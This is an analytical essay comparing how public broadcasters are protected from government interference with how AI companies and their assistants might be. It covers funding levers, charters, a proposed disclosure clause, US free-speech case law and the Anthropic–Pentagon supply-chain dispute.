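| Germany | All 16 states, on KEF's advice | Normally four years | Verifiable reasons such as the burden on households, but not media policy | The old contribution continues |
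| United States, until 2025 | Congress and the president | Approved two years ahead, but Congress could cancel it | Any | The money stops |

### Funding and the health of democracy

Countries that fund public media well tend to be healthier democracies. Neff and Pickard (2021), in *Funding Democracy*, compared 33 countries using the Economist Intelligence Unit's 10-point democracy index. The correlation between a country's score and its public media's income per head was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The share of that income that came from public sources correlated only weakly with the score (0.175).

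Neff and Pickard also recorded whether each country had five legal protections: a licence fee or similar charge, funding fixed for several years, a founding law or charter, a separation between supervisors and managers, and a board that no single politician appoints. When they tested all five together, only multi-year funding had a statistically significant link with the overall score. A licence fee did not, which fits the British experience, where direct payment from viewers matters less than who sets the fee and for how long.

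The result rests on only seven countries with multi-year funding: Australia, Britain, Denmark, Germany, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. Their average democracy score was 9.2, compared with 7.9 for the other 26. But all seven are rich, and the test of the five protections did not account for wealth. National income per head correlated with the democracy score almost as strongly (0.732) as media funding did. Multi-year funding is evidently not necessary for a high score, since Finland, Ireland, Canada and New Zealand all scored above 9.2 without it.

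Politicians' respect for broadcasters could also explain the link, as it could in Hanretty's comparison. The index counts media freedom as part of democracy, which builds in some of the correlation. The sample also left out authoritarian and semi-authoritarian countries, where governments may pay generously for obedient broadcasters. Hungary, which was not in the sample, budgeted more than €40 per inhabitant for its captured public media in 2025. Neff and Pickard say their comparison cannot establish cause. They suggest a "virtuous circle" in which wealth, public media and democracy strengthen one another. This is plausible, but several other explanations would produce the same figures.

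### What AI companies need from governments

Governments can affect both the customers and the investors that AI companies depend on for money. The companies may therefore be less protected than they seem to be compared with broadcasters, even though most of their funders are private and no minister sets their income.

Contracts are the most visible financial connection between the government and AI companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and several companies offered their assistants to civilian agencies for a dollar or less. Such low prices suggest the companies valued the relationship more than the revenue. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts since then, though the sums remain small for companies that take in more than $10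 billion a year.

A government can also make its other suppliers stop doing business with a company. Since 2020 US law has barred federal agencies from contracting with firms that rely on certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, even if they use it for work unrelated to the government. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company with such a label can lose private customers who have no complaint about its product.

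Developers also depend on governments for their data centres. xAI needed a county permit to run gas turbines at its Memphis site, and in 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites for private AI data centres, which would make the government the developers' landlord. Building abroad requires export licences for the chips. Microsoft needed them for its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is also building.

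Governments have become lenders and shareholders too. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. The same month OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government guarantee for the industry's borrowing, then said that the company was not seeking one. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Abu Dhabi's state fund MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has bought shares in Anthropic.

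Most of these powers exist for good reasons, even if officials can misuse them. Permits protect neighbours from air pollution, and export licences keep advanced chips from hostile armies.

### A small contract and a large threat

Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year. Federal contracts bring in 2% of that, or $400 million, and private firms that also sell to the government bring in another 40%, or $8 billion. An official wants the company's assistant to give answers about hospital waiting times that are friendlier to the government. The company expects to lose $50 million in subscriptions if it agrees.

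If the official can threaten only the contracts, the company expects to lose by refusing only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in eight ($50 million divided by $400 million). Many companies would refuse. But if the government can forbid its contractors to do any business with the company, $8.4 billion is at risk, and the company expects to lose by refusing if it thinks the chance is above about one in 170. The official then hardly needs to make a threat, because seeing another company punished this way is enough.

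A narrower ban would do much less damage. Suppose the government forbade contractors to use the assistant on government work, but let them use it for everything else. If government work accounted for an eighth of what these firms spend on the assistant, the company would lose $1 billion in revenue from them, plus its own contracts with the government.

These figures leave out factors that would make a real company more willing to refuse. A court might suspend the ban, contractors might lobby against it, and some customers might admire the refusal. The figures also leave out a risk that would make the company less willing. The firms that rent computing power to AI developers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are themselves large federal contractors, so a complete ban could leave the company without the computers it runs on.

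### Caps, contracts, shares and endowments

The simplest protection would be to cap the share of a company's revenue that comes from the government. This would have helped in Hungary, where some newspapers got most of their revenue from state advertising. But the company in the example would easily meet a 5% cap and remain just as exposed. Also counting revenue from government contractors would address that risk, but nearly every large firm sells something to the government, so hardly any AI company could comply.

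Longer contracts that an agency could end only for a stated cause would make sudden retaliation harder. American federal contracts normally let the government end them whenever it judges this to be in its interest, paying for work done but not for the profit the supplier expected from the rest. An agency could keep that right but have to explain its decision in writing, and pay more if the reason was not price, performance or a change in its needs.

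Germany's experience suggests that a duty to give reasons achieves little if enforcing it takes two years. And a secure contract protects only the $400 million. The duty would be far more useful if it applied to blacklisting, because the government would then have to state its evidence and hear the company's reply before any contractor had to act.

A state that buys shares in an AI company can give up its voting rights, which stops officials from choosing managers through the shareholders' meeting. The US government came close to this when it bought shares in Intel, taking no board seat and agreeing to vote with the company's directors on most matters. By contrast, the Chinese state's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with a director. Giving up votes doesn't stop officials from pressuring a company in other ways. Two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government owned no shares in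 the company, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. A state shareholder also profits when the company does well, which gives it a reason to treat that company leniently and its rivals harshly.

An endowment gives the strongest protection because the provider already has the money. Congress could cancel CPB's future funding because it had not yet paid out the money. Deegan's *Public Media 2028* proposes a permanent endowment of £20 billion for public service news in Britain. Its trustees could spend 4% of it, or £800 million, each year without another funding settlement. A future parliament could still seize the fund, but it would have to do so openly.

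Endowments suit newsrooms better than AI developers. Drawing the same 4% a year, a developer that spends $30 billion annually would need an endowment of $750 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth some $130 billion, but a fortune held in the company's own shares would shrink just when the government attacked the company. An endowment could more realistically fund a much smaller body, such as one that tests assistants for political slant.

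### The government's freedom to choose what it buys

All the protections for contracts face the same objection, that a government must be free to choose its suppliers. Voters elect governments partly to decide how to spend public money. A newspaper has no right to a ministry's subscription, and it is hard to see why an AI company should have a right to a government contract. An agency has to be able to drop an assistant that makes mistakes, costs too much or comes with restrictions that get in the way of the agency's work. If ending a contract is expensive, established companies can neglect their public customers, and a better newcomer has to wait years for a chance.

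The objection is right about the government's own purchases. A health ministry may reject an assistant that handles patient records badly, and it may insist on a formal tone in the version it buys. But it can get a good product without making the purchase depend on what the company's assistant tells everyone else, and without stopping third parties from buying.

Motives are often mixed, however. A government with a real security concern about a supplier has reason to worry about contractors who handle its secrets, but an official who wants revenge can cite the same concern. If a ban covered only government work, no one would have to guess the motive. The agency could still keep the product away from its own data and projects, and the company in the example would risk $1.4 billion instead of $8.4 billion.

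## Charters and editorial firewalls

Even when a provider's board and budget are protected from government control, an official can ask staff to make the AI assistant's answers more favourable to the government. A written guarantee of independence gives staff grounds to refuse. This guarantee may be a charter, which sets out what an organisation is for and who may direct it, or an editorial firewall, which bars officials or owners from intervening in individual content decisions.

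Whether such a guarantee holds depends partly on its wording, which must be precise enough for both sides to know when someone has broken it. Someone other than the person under pressure must be able to enforce it, and neither the government nor the provider should be able to rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### The BBC

In May 1926 British unions called a general strike in support of the coal miners, and most newspapers stopped printing. The BBC was then a private company with a licence from the Post Office, and the government could take it over in an emergency. Winston Churchill, then chancellor, wanted to do so, but the cabinet held back. The government still got much of what it wanted. The BBC's managing director, John Reith, carried union statements in the news, but he kept the Labour leader off the air and delayed a peace appeal by the Archbishop of Canterbury until the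 strike was nearly over. Reith wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial".

A royal charter turned the BBC from a company into a public corporation in January 1927. Article 3 of the current charter requires the BBC to be independent, particularly in editorial and creative decisions, but makes that independence subject to the rest of the charter, to other laws and to an agreement with the culture secretary. In that agreement, published by the UK government, both sides affirm the BBC's independence, and the BBC accepts "obligations which restrict, to some extent, its future freedom of action".

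A minister told parliament that any minister could require the BBC to broadcast an announcement, and could request other material in an emergency, but that the BBC could tell its audience a minister had asked (Hansard, 1972). This right to disclose was a useful safeguard. Disclosure also softened a much harsher order in 1988, when the home secretary banned broadcasters from carrying the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and several other Northern Irish groups. Until the government lifted the ban in 1994, the BBC told viewers about it and had actors read the words, so the audience knew about the censorship and who was responsible for it.

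An informal request damaged the BBC's independence in 1985. Leon Brittan, the home secretary, wrote to the BBC asking it not to show a documentary featuring the Sinn Féin politician Martin McGuinness. Brittan could have tried to forbid the programme, but then he would have had to defend the ban. The BBC's governors watched the film and withdrew it themselves. Because the letter was public, journalists could protest. They went on strike for a day, and the BBC showed the film that autumn with small changes.

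The charter's main weakness is that ministers write it. It expires on 31 December 2027, and the UK government's consultation paper *Britain's Story* (2025) began the work on its replacement. The government will publish a draft for parliament to debate, but the BBC will meanwhile be reporting on the people who decide its future. The agreement can change before the charter expires, as it did in May 2022 and December 2025, although the BBC consented to the latest changes.

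In March 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, proposed making the BBC's charter permanent. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) criticised the proposal as insufficient. A permanent charter would end the risk, every ten years, that the BBC could lose its legal basis, but it would achieve little else if ministers could still amend the terms, choose the chair and set the licence fee. The government had not settled its proposals when a committee of MPs reported in October, according to UK Parliament.

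### Voice of America

Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, has firmer protection because its charter is a law, which only Congress can change. The charter, passed in 1976, requires VOA's news to be "accurate, objective, and comprehensive", but it also requires VOA to present American policies "clearly and effectively". A later law requires officials to respect the broadcaster's "professional independence and integrity", but neither law lists what officials may not do.

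In June 2020 the outgoing board of Voice of America's parent agency adopted a rule (Federal Register, 2020) that barred anyone in the executive branch, and anyone at the broadcaster outside the newsroom, from trying to "direct, pressure, coerce, threaten, interfere with, or otherwise impermissibly influence" journalists in their work. An editor who gave in also broke the rule. Officials could still complain about a story, request a correction or give an interview, as they might with any other news organisation.

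The rule lasted four and a half months. A new chief executive, Michael Pack, repealed it in October and explained why in the U.S. Agency for Global Media's *Repeal of Regulation Entitled Firewall and Highest Standards of Professional Journalism* (2020). He correctly noted that the law also requires VOA to be consistent with American foreign policy, and argued that a regulation could not keep the president's appointee out of that work. He also read "professional independence" as professionalism and technical excellence. That reading leaves the word "independence" with almost no meaning, but the law was vague enough to allow it.

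The repeal left the underlying laws in place, as the Committee to Protect Journalists noted in *Head of USAGM removes firewall regulation aimed to protect editorial independence* (2020). Less than a month later, a federal judge ruled that leaders of the US Agency for Global Media had violated the First Amendment by intervening in editorial matters, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Turner v. US Agency for Global Media*.

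The laws faced a harder test in March 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to shrink to the legal minimum. It put more than 1,000 VOA employees on leave and stopped nearly all broadcasts. Employees sued, and in April Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to restore enough programming for VOA to serve as "a consistently reliable and authoritative source of news" (quoted in D.C. Circuit, 2025). The charter's broad language helped the employees this time, because a broadcaster that is off the air fails even a loose reading of that standard.

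Lamberth ruled in March 2026 that Kari Lake, the Trump ally who had led the cuts, had run the agency unlawfully. Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026) reports that the ruling voided her layoffs. Ten days later Lamberth ordered the agency to bring back more than 1,000 employees.

The most precise protection concerned VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz. The law allows a director's removal only after a majority vote of a bipartisan advisory board. Hoyt (2026) reports in *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute* that Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members, so it could not vote. On 10 November an appeals court ruled unanimously that the agency therefore could not remove Abramowitz. A lawyer quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal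 appeals court rules* (2026) said the ruling recognised "both the importance and legality of those protections".

These victories have restored only part of the broadcaster. *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, compiled by Save VOA campaigners, lists eight broadcast languages in October 2026, down from 49, and English is not among them. In September Lamberth was still asking how much the agency had spent of the $653 million Congress had approved. The government argues that new policies have made parts of the cases moot.

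Courts have also found it easier to decide whether VOA must exist than what officials may do inside it. In *Newhouse v. U.S. Agency for Global Media* (2026), four journalists and two press freedom groups allege that by January 2026, before the war with Iran, an employee of VOA's parent agency was running the Persian service. They say this person insisted on approving every guest, and that the service muted a protest in Norway when the crowd began chanting in support of Iran's exiled royal family. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, but Lake said openly in February 2026 that VOA was "getting the President's message out".

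Lake objected in July 2025, in a remark quoted in *Newhouse v. U.S. Agency for Global Media*, that the firewall meant the president could not phone VOA and stop a broadcast. The objection has some force, since taxpayers fund the broadcaster and somebody should answer for its mistakes. But the 2020 rule still let the agency's head set standards, review work afterwards and choose which languages to prioritise. VOA also broadcasts editorials labelled as the government's opinion, which let a president reach its audience without controlling the news.

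A bill described by Senator Murphy's office would let the State Department's inspector general investigate officials who interfere. The inspector general could act faster than a court, but only while the president leaves them in office.

### The share that protects Reuters

The news agency Reuters has a private version of such a guarantee. In 1941 its newspaper owners agreed that Reuters should never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction", and that it should keep its integrity, independence and freedom from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special share to a separate company whose directors act as trustees of these principles.

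The share normally has no influence on the business. But if an outsider acquires 15% or more of the votes, the trustees can use the share to outvote that outsider. The company also needs the trustees' consent to change the rules that protect the share, so managers under pressure cannot remove those rules on their own.

The trustees made their one large exception in 2008, when the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters. They allowed the Thomson family's holding company to own a majority of the combined business in return for a promise to support the principles. This probably gave Reuters a stable owner, but majority ownership is hard to reconcile with the phrase about "any one interest".

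A special share also doesn't protect against payments that leave ownership unchanged. British government papers released decades later showed that ministers had secretly financed some of Reuters' reporting on the Middle East and Latin America in the late 1960s and 1970s, passing the payments through the BBC. Officials expected some influence in return, though it is unclear whether they got any. Reuters already had its principles but not yet the special share, which would have made no difference because nobody was trying to buy the agency.

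### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act is harder for any one government to rewrite, because an amendment needs the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states. Article 4 forbids states and their regulators to interfere in editorial decisions or "try to influence" them, so even a failed attempt is a violation, as it was under VOA's 2020 rule. Article 5 requires states to choose the heads of public service broadcasters through open procedures, dismiss them early only in exceptional cases and with reasons, and give the broadcasters adequate and predictable funding.

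National courts can apply the Act directly, and the European Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice. Both routes are slow. The Act came into force in May 2024, but Article 5 did not apply until August 2025. Between those dates, Slovakia's parliament abolished its public broadcaster and set up a new one, ending the director-general's term. The Commission opened a case against Hungary in December 2025, four months before voters removed Orbán's government. The early record is therefore weak evidence of whether the Act can stop a determined government. Hungary had also shown that a state can satisfy Article 5 on paper while a ministry directs the news.

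The European Media Freedom Act probably does not protect AI assistants. It covers services that offer programmes or press publications under someone's editorial responsibility, and nobody at an AI company reviews each answer before the user reads it. Another article gives news outlets some protection from removal by large platforms, but only if they declare that they don't publish AI-generated material without human review.

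### What AI companies have promised

An assistant's closest equivalent to a charter is its behaviour document, the developer's published statement of how the model should act. OpenAI and Anthropic have written long ones. Google publishes a much shorter description of how the Gemini app should respond, and xAI has published Grok's system prompts since the "white genocide" incident of May 2025.

| Document | Political even-handedness | Governments | Concentration of power |
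|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) | The assistant has no agenda of its own and describes significant views fairly | No special authority; OpenAI promises openness about important changes due to local law | No use for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding civic participation |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Balanced by default, with few unsolicited opinions; customers can adjust this | No special authority; their legitimacy matters when a request involves power | Claude must refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic |
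| Google's guidance for Gemini | A range of views when the user asks for an opinion without giving one | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| xAI's published system prompts | Instructions to seek the truth and consult varied sources | No specific rule | No specific rule |

OpenAI's Model Spec has the most useful wording for the hospital example. It treats hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial subjects as possible forms of steering. An assistant that left out the auditor's report to please the ministry would violate the spec.

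Anthropic's constitution goes further on power, comparing Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation would-be dictators have historically needed, and who could refuse. Its tests of legitimacy include whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and elections, and acts openly. These provisions may help when an official asks Claude to plan the arrest of journalists, but they help much less when the company changes Claude's training at a minister's request, because the model will not normally know about the request.

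Both documents rank instructions by who gives them, with the developer first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the user. An official who types a demand into ChatGPT has no more authority than any other user, but gains the highest authority by persuading the developer. Neither document sets out in detail how the company will respond to such a request from a government.

Exceptions can weaken these commitments. OpenAI promises that local versions of ChatGPT will not override the Model Spec's firmer rules except where the law requires it, but a government can widen that exception by changing the law. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but not every specialised one, and the models it leaves out could include one made for a government customer.

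Each company can change its own document without outside consent. OpenAI keeps earlier versions online, so readers can at least compare them. Users have no clear right to enforce any of these texts. A regulator might treat a broken promise as consumer deception. But the documents describe aims, and their developers admit that models often fall short of them, so a broken promise would look much like an honest failure of training.

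California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. The law concerns catastrophic risks, but a legislature could use the same method to make companies' promises about government requests binding.

### A model clause

A useful promise would cover the company's conduct, which outsiders can check more easily than a model's motives. It could read:

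Under a model charter clause, an AI company may not change how its models answer, refuse or choose sources on a political subject because a public authority, or anyone acting for one, has ordered, requested, rewarded or threatened to force the change, unless the company discloses it. Within 14 days, the company must publish the authority's name, the request, any legal basis for it and the resulting change. If the law forbids this, the company must inform an independent reviewer immediately and publish when the law allows. The company must also log every approach by a public authority about political answers and give the log to the reviewer. If it changes answers on the same subject within six months of an approach, it must disclose the change or prove to the reviewer that it had another reason. The reviewer or any user may ask a court to order disclosure, and employees may report breaches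 to the reviewer without penalty. Any amendment to the clause needs the reviewer's consent and twelve months' public notice.

"Political subject" would mean governments, officials, parties, elections and public policy. "Change" would cover changes to training text, post-training, system prompts, search and filters, because an official blocked at one layer could try another. The list of forbidden methods resembles VOA's 2020 rule, the disclosure follows the BBC's practice, and the reviewer's veto over amendments works like the trustees' consent at Reuters. Users who sued could win disclosure but not money, which should discourage frivolous lawsuits.

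The clause allows the company to obey government orders. A flat ban on compliance would be simpler, but no company can promise to defy every valid order in every country where it operates. A shameless company could still announce each concession and carry on, but users, journalists and rival companies would then at least know what to look for.

A company may have to change an assistant's answers to comply with a lawful court order. If an assistant wrongly calls a mayor a fraudster and the mayor wins in court, the company stops repeating the claim and publishes the order so readers can see that the claim was false. If a Turkish court orders an assistant to stop criticising the president, the company may have to comply in Turkey, but users there and abroad will learn why the answers changed. Secret orders are harder to handle because the reviewer would know about them, but the public might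 wait years to find out. The reviewer should therefore live in a country whose courts are not controlled by the government involved.

A foreign health ministry may reasonably buy a customised assistant that answers in the local language and uses official forms. Those changes are not political. If the ministry also wants the assistant to avoid criticism of the ruling party, the company must publish that condition. A notice on a website in another language would be little use to a patient in a waiting room, so a good contract would also require a label in the assistant itself. Users would then know whose political line they were getting, but disclosure would not give them an alternative if they had none. If the company carried the restriction over into the version everyone else uses, it would have to disclose that too.

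In a hypothetical case, a deputy minister privately calls the chief executive, complains that the assistant's answers about hospital waits are unfair, and mentions that the company's data centre permit is still under review. The deputy minister gives no order and makes no explicit threat. Two weeks later, someone adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to rely on official statistics. A clause that only banned changes made "because of" the call would fail, since the company could say it had long planned the change. The six-month rule requires the company to prove that it had, for example with a dated draft from before the call.

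The chief executive might not log the call, but the clause makes that riskier by involving more people. If two people know a secret and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it, it comes out about 10% of the time. If ten people know, it comes out about 40% of the time. An engineer who has to record the reason for every political change is one more person who may ask where the instruction came from. A false log would also be a checkable lie about the company's conduct, which is easier to address under consumer protection law than a dispute about political truth.

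Officials would sometimes have good reasons to contact an AI company. A ministry that spots a wrong vaccination date should be able to report it, just as Voice of America's rule allowed officials to request corrections. Logging these requests takes some time, but Google has published counts of governments' removal requests since 2010, so a large company can manage the work.

### If the company rewrites the promise

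A company under enough pressure could delete a protective clause from its charter. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together. Google may not have been under pressure, but nobody outside the company could have stopped the change.

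The twelve-month notice would stop an official who wants more favourable answers before a spring election, but a government with four years in office could wait it out, so the reviewer must also consent. This requirement has to be in the company's articles or in a contract with the reviewer, because the company could delete a promise in a blog post as easily as the clause itself. The government would then put pressure on the reviewer, who should therefore have no contracts, permits or export licences that the government could take away.

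A government could still pass a law that overrides the clause, or shareholders could replace the articles if the reviewer's veto did not cover them. Both would be public, as would a request for the reviewer's permission to drop the clause, so an official who wanted a favour would have to argue for it openly.

Making an AI behaviour document hard to amend delays corrections, which it often needs. OpenAI issued several versions of its Model Spec in 2025 alone, and delaying each by a year would have left known mistakes in place. A company should therefore make only the clause against government capture hard to change and leave the rest of the document open to revision.

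## Courts and free-speech law

A promise to disclose government pressure helps people find out about it, but it takes a court to order an official to stop. In the United States, such an order would usually rest on the First Amendment, which bars the government from suppressing speech directly or by making a private company do it. Officials may still express opinions. For example, a health secretary may tell an AI company that its assistant's answer about hospital waits is wrong, but may not threaten the company's data centre permit to get a more favourable answer.

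### Persuasion and threats

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to keep immoral books away from young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. It sent wholesalers lists of books it objected to, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One wholesaler stopped filling orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops, and four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that this was censorship, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

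*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's insurers and banks, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), Vullo listed legal violations at Lloyd's and offered to go easy on them if it stopped insuring gun groups, which it then agreed to do. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment, even though some of the insurance was illegal. Courts ask whether someone could reasonably take the official's words as a threat. They consider the official's tone and power over the company, any mention of consequences, and how the company understood the message.

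The NRA established the legal principle but recovered no damages. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed its claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. White House staff had sent angry messages to Facebook, and officials had talked publicly about changing the law that shields platforms from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials' conduct amounted to a threat. The plaintiffs had to trace a particular removal to a particular official's demand, but the platforms had started restricting such posts for their own reasons before many of the officials' contacts with them. The plaintiffs also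 wanted an order against future pressure, but the pressure had largely ended. Three dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff, who ran health groups on Facebook, had standing.

### Would the same law protect an assistant?

Suppose an official leans on an AI company, and its assistant stops mentioning the auditor's report on hospital waits. A court would stop the official only if four things were true:

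1. The assistant's answers are protected speech, or information that users have a right to receive.
2. The official made a threat and did not just give advice.
3. The threat caused the change in the answers.
4. The company, or someone else with standing, sues.

The best precedent for treating AI answers as speech is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers make similar choices when they train and instruct a model. They add that the court has protected video games, whose content also depends on what the user does. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking.

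When an AI assistant answers a user, nobody at the company chooses the answer or even knows what it was. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court left open how the law treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted in a separate opinion that every decision an AI tool makes expresses a human judgment. Anne Conway, a trial judge in Florida, went further in May 2025, in a lawsuit that a mother brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether chatbot output is speech.

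This objection is strong when a model states a falsehood by accident, because the falsehood expresses nobody's view. It is much weaker when a developer has written a policy, such as OpenAI's rule against hiding relevant facts, and trained the model to follow it. An official who wants different political answers is attacking that policy. Developers may still hesitate to make this argument, because a company that calls every answer its own speech will find it harder to disown one that defames someone.

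Courts can protect users' right to receive information without deciding who is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court protected the recipients without deciding whether foreign governments had any rights. Conway likewise let Character.AI invoke its users' rights. Users who sue for themselves face a higher barrier, because *Murthy* requires them to have a concrete connection to the speaker, beyond wanting to hear it. A paying subscriber might have one, but would first have to find out that the assistant had left something out.

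Proving a threat is difficult because officials need to be able to complain. If a company is persuaded by a ministry's criticism and corrects the assistant, nobody has coerced it. If a deputy minister mentions a pending permit while complaining about the assistant's answers about hospitals, that would probably count as coercion under *Vullo*, at least if the ministry controls the permit. But an official can also say nothing and rely on the company to remember how a competitor was punished.

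Courts can identify officials' motives more easily when officials carelessly reveal them in public. In October 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly ruled that President Trump could not, for now, keep more than 70 CNN, MS NOW and Politico journalists out of the White House. The administration cited national security, but NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026) reports that Kelly relied repeatedly on Trump's own posts to conclude that the real aim was friendlier coverage.

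In a case about an AI assistant, causation may be the hardest element to prove. *Murthy* failed even though the plaintiffs knew which posts had disappeared and when. An AI company may bundle hundreds of changes into one round of post-training, with a plausible technical reason for each. A court can order the company to hand over its records, but usually only after the plaintiff has presented enough facts to avoid dismissal, and those facts are in the records. A dated log of government requests, as in the model clause, would give the plaintiff those facts without a court order.

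Finally, the company may prefer to give in. In December 2024 ABC News agreed to pay $15 million towards Trump's presidential library to settle his defamation suit, which many lawyers thought the network could win. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle his suit over the editing of a CBS interview. At the time, Paramount needed approval for a merger from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, and it received that approval about three weeks later. Paramount denied that the settlement and the approval were connected, and because it settled, no court examined whether they were.

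ABC's owner, Disney, later chose to fight. In 2026 the FCC began an early review of the licences of all the stations ABC owns, and in November a judge blocked the review as a probable violation of the First Amendment. Folkenflik (2026), in *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*, quotes Disney's chief executive as saying the company was "very principled on this". Those who sue the administration often win. Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026) cites an August Reuters count of 75 rulings against the second Trump administration in 93 First Amendment cases. That count leaves out everyone who settled or quietly complied, and people are more likely to sue when their case is strong.

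Because all four conditions must hold, a court may be unlikely to stop the pressure even when each condition is fairly likely. Suppose a company's answers have an 80% chance of counting as protected, the official's words a 70% chance of counting as a threat, and proof of causation and a willing plaintiff a 50% chance each. If these odds were independent, a court would stop the pressure 14% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5). In practice they are linked, because a recorded threat makes the official's intent and the cause of the change easier to prove, and makes the company more likely to sue. Courts will therefore catch few officials who apply pressure discreetly, though they will catch many who do so blatantly.

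### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest American dispute between a government and an AI company concerned what customers may do with a model. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but gave up most of its other restrictions.

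On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

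The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict a model during a military operation. It pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, but Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

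Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures before her in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but finds that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the memo justifying the designation cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The government therefore had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and it failed to.

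A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show that the majority also considered Anthropic's advocacy protected and the exclusion harmful, but saw no causal link between them. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a large contract in 2025 and acted only when the company rejected a contract term.

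| | Court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The ban on federal use, the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on procurement security |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, since nothing suggested it would sabotage its model | Yes, since it controls how Claude behaves, whatever its motives |
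| Result | Measures struck down | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The timeline in the Washington ruling explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude and kept it out of its systems. It doesn't explain why a firm that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for payroll, but only Lin was reviewing that ban. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower law. The two courts did disagree about the government's motive. Lin's demand for proof seems better suited to a case in which officials had announced their anger in public.

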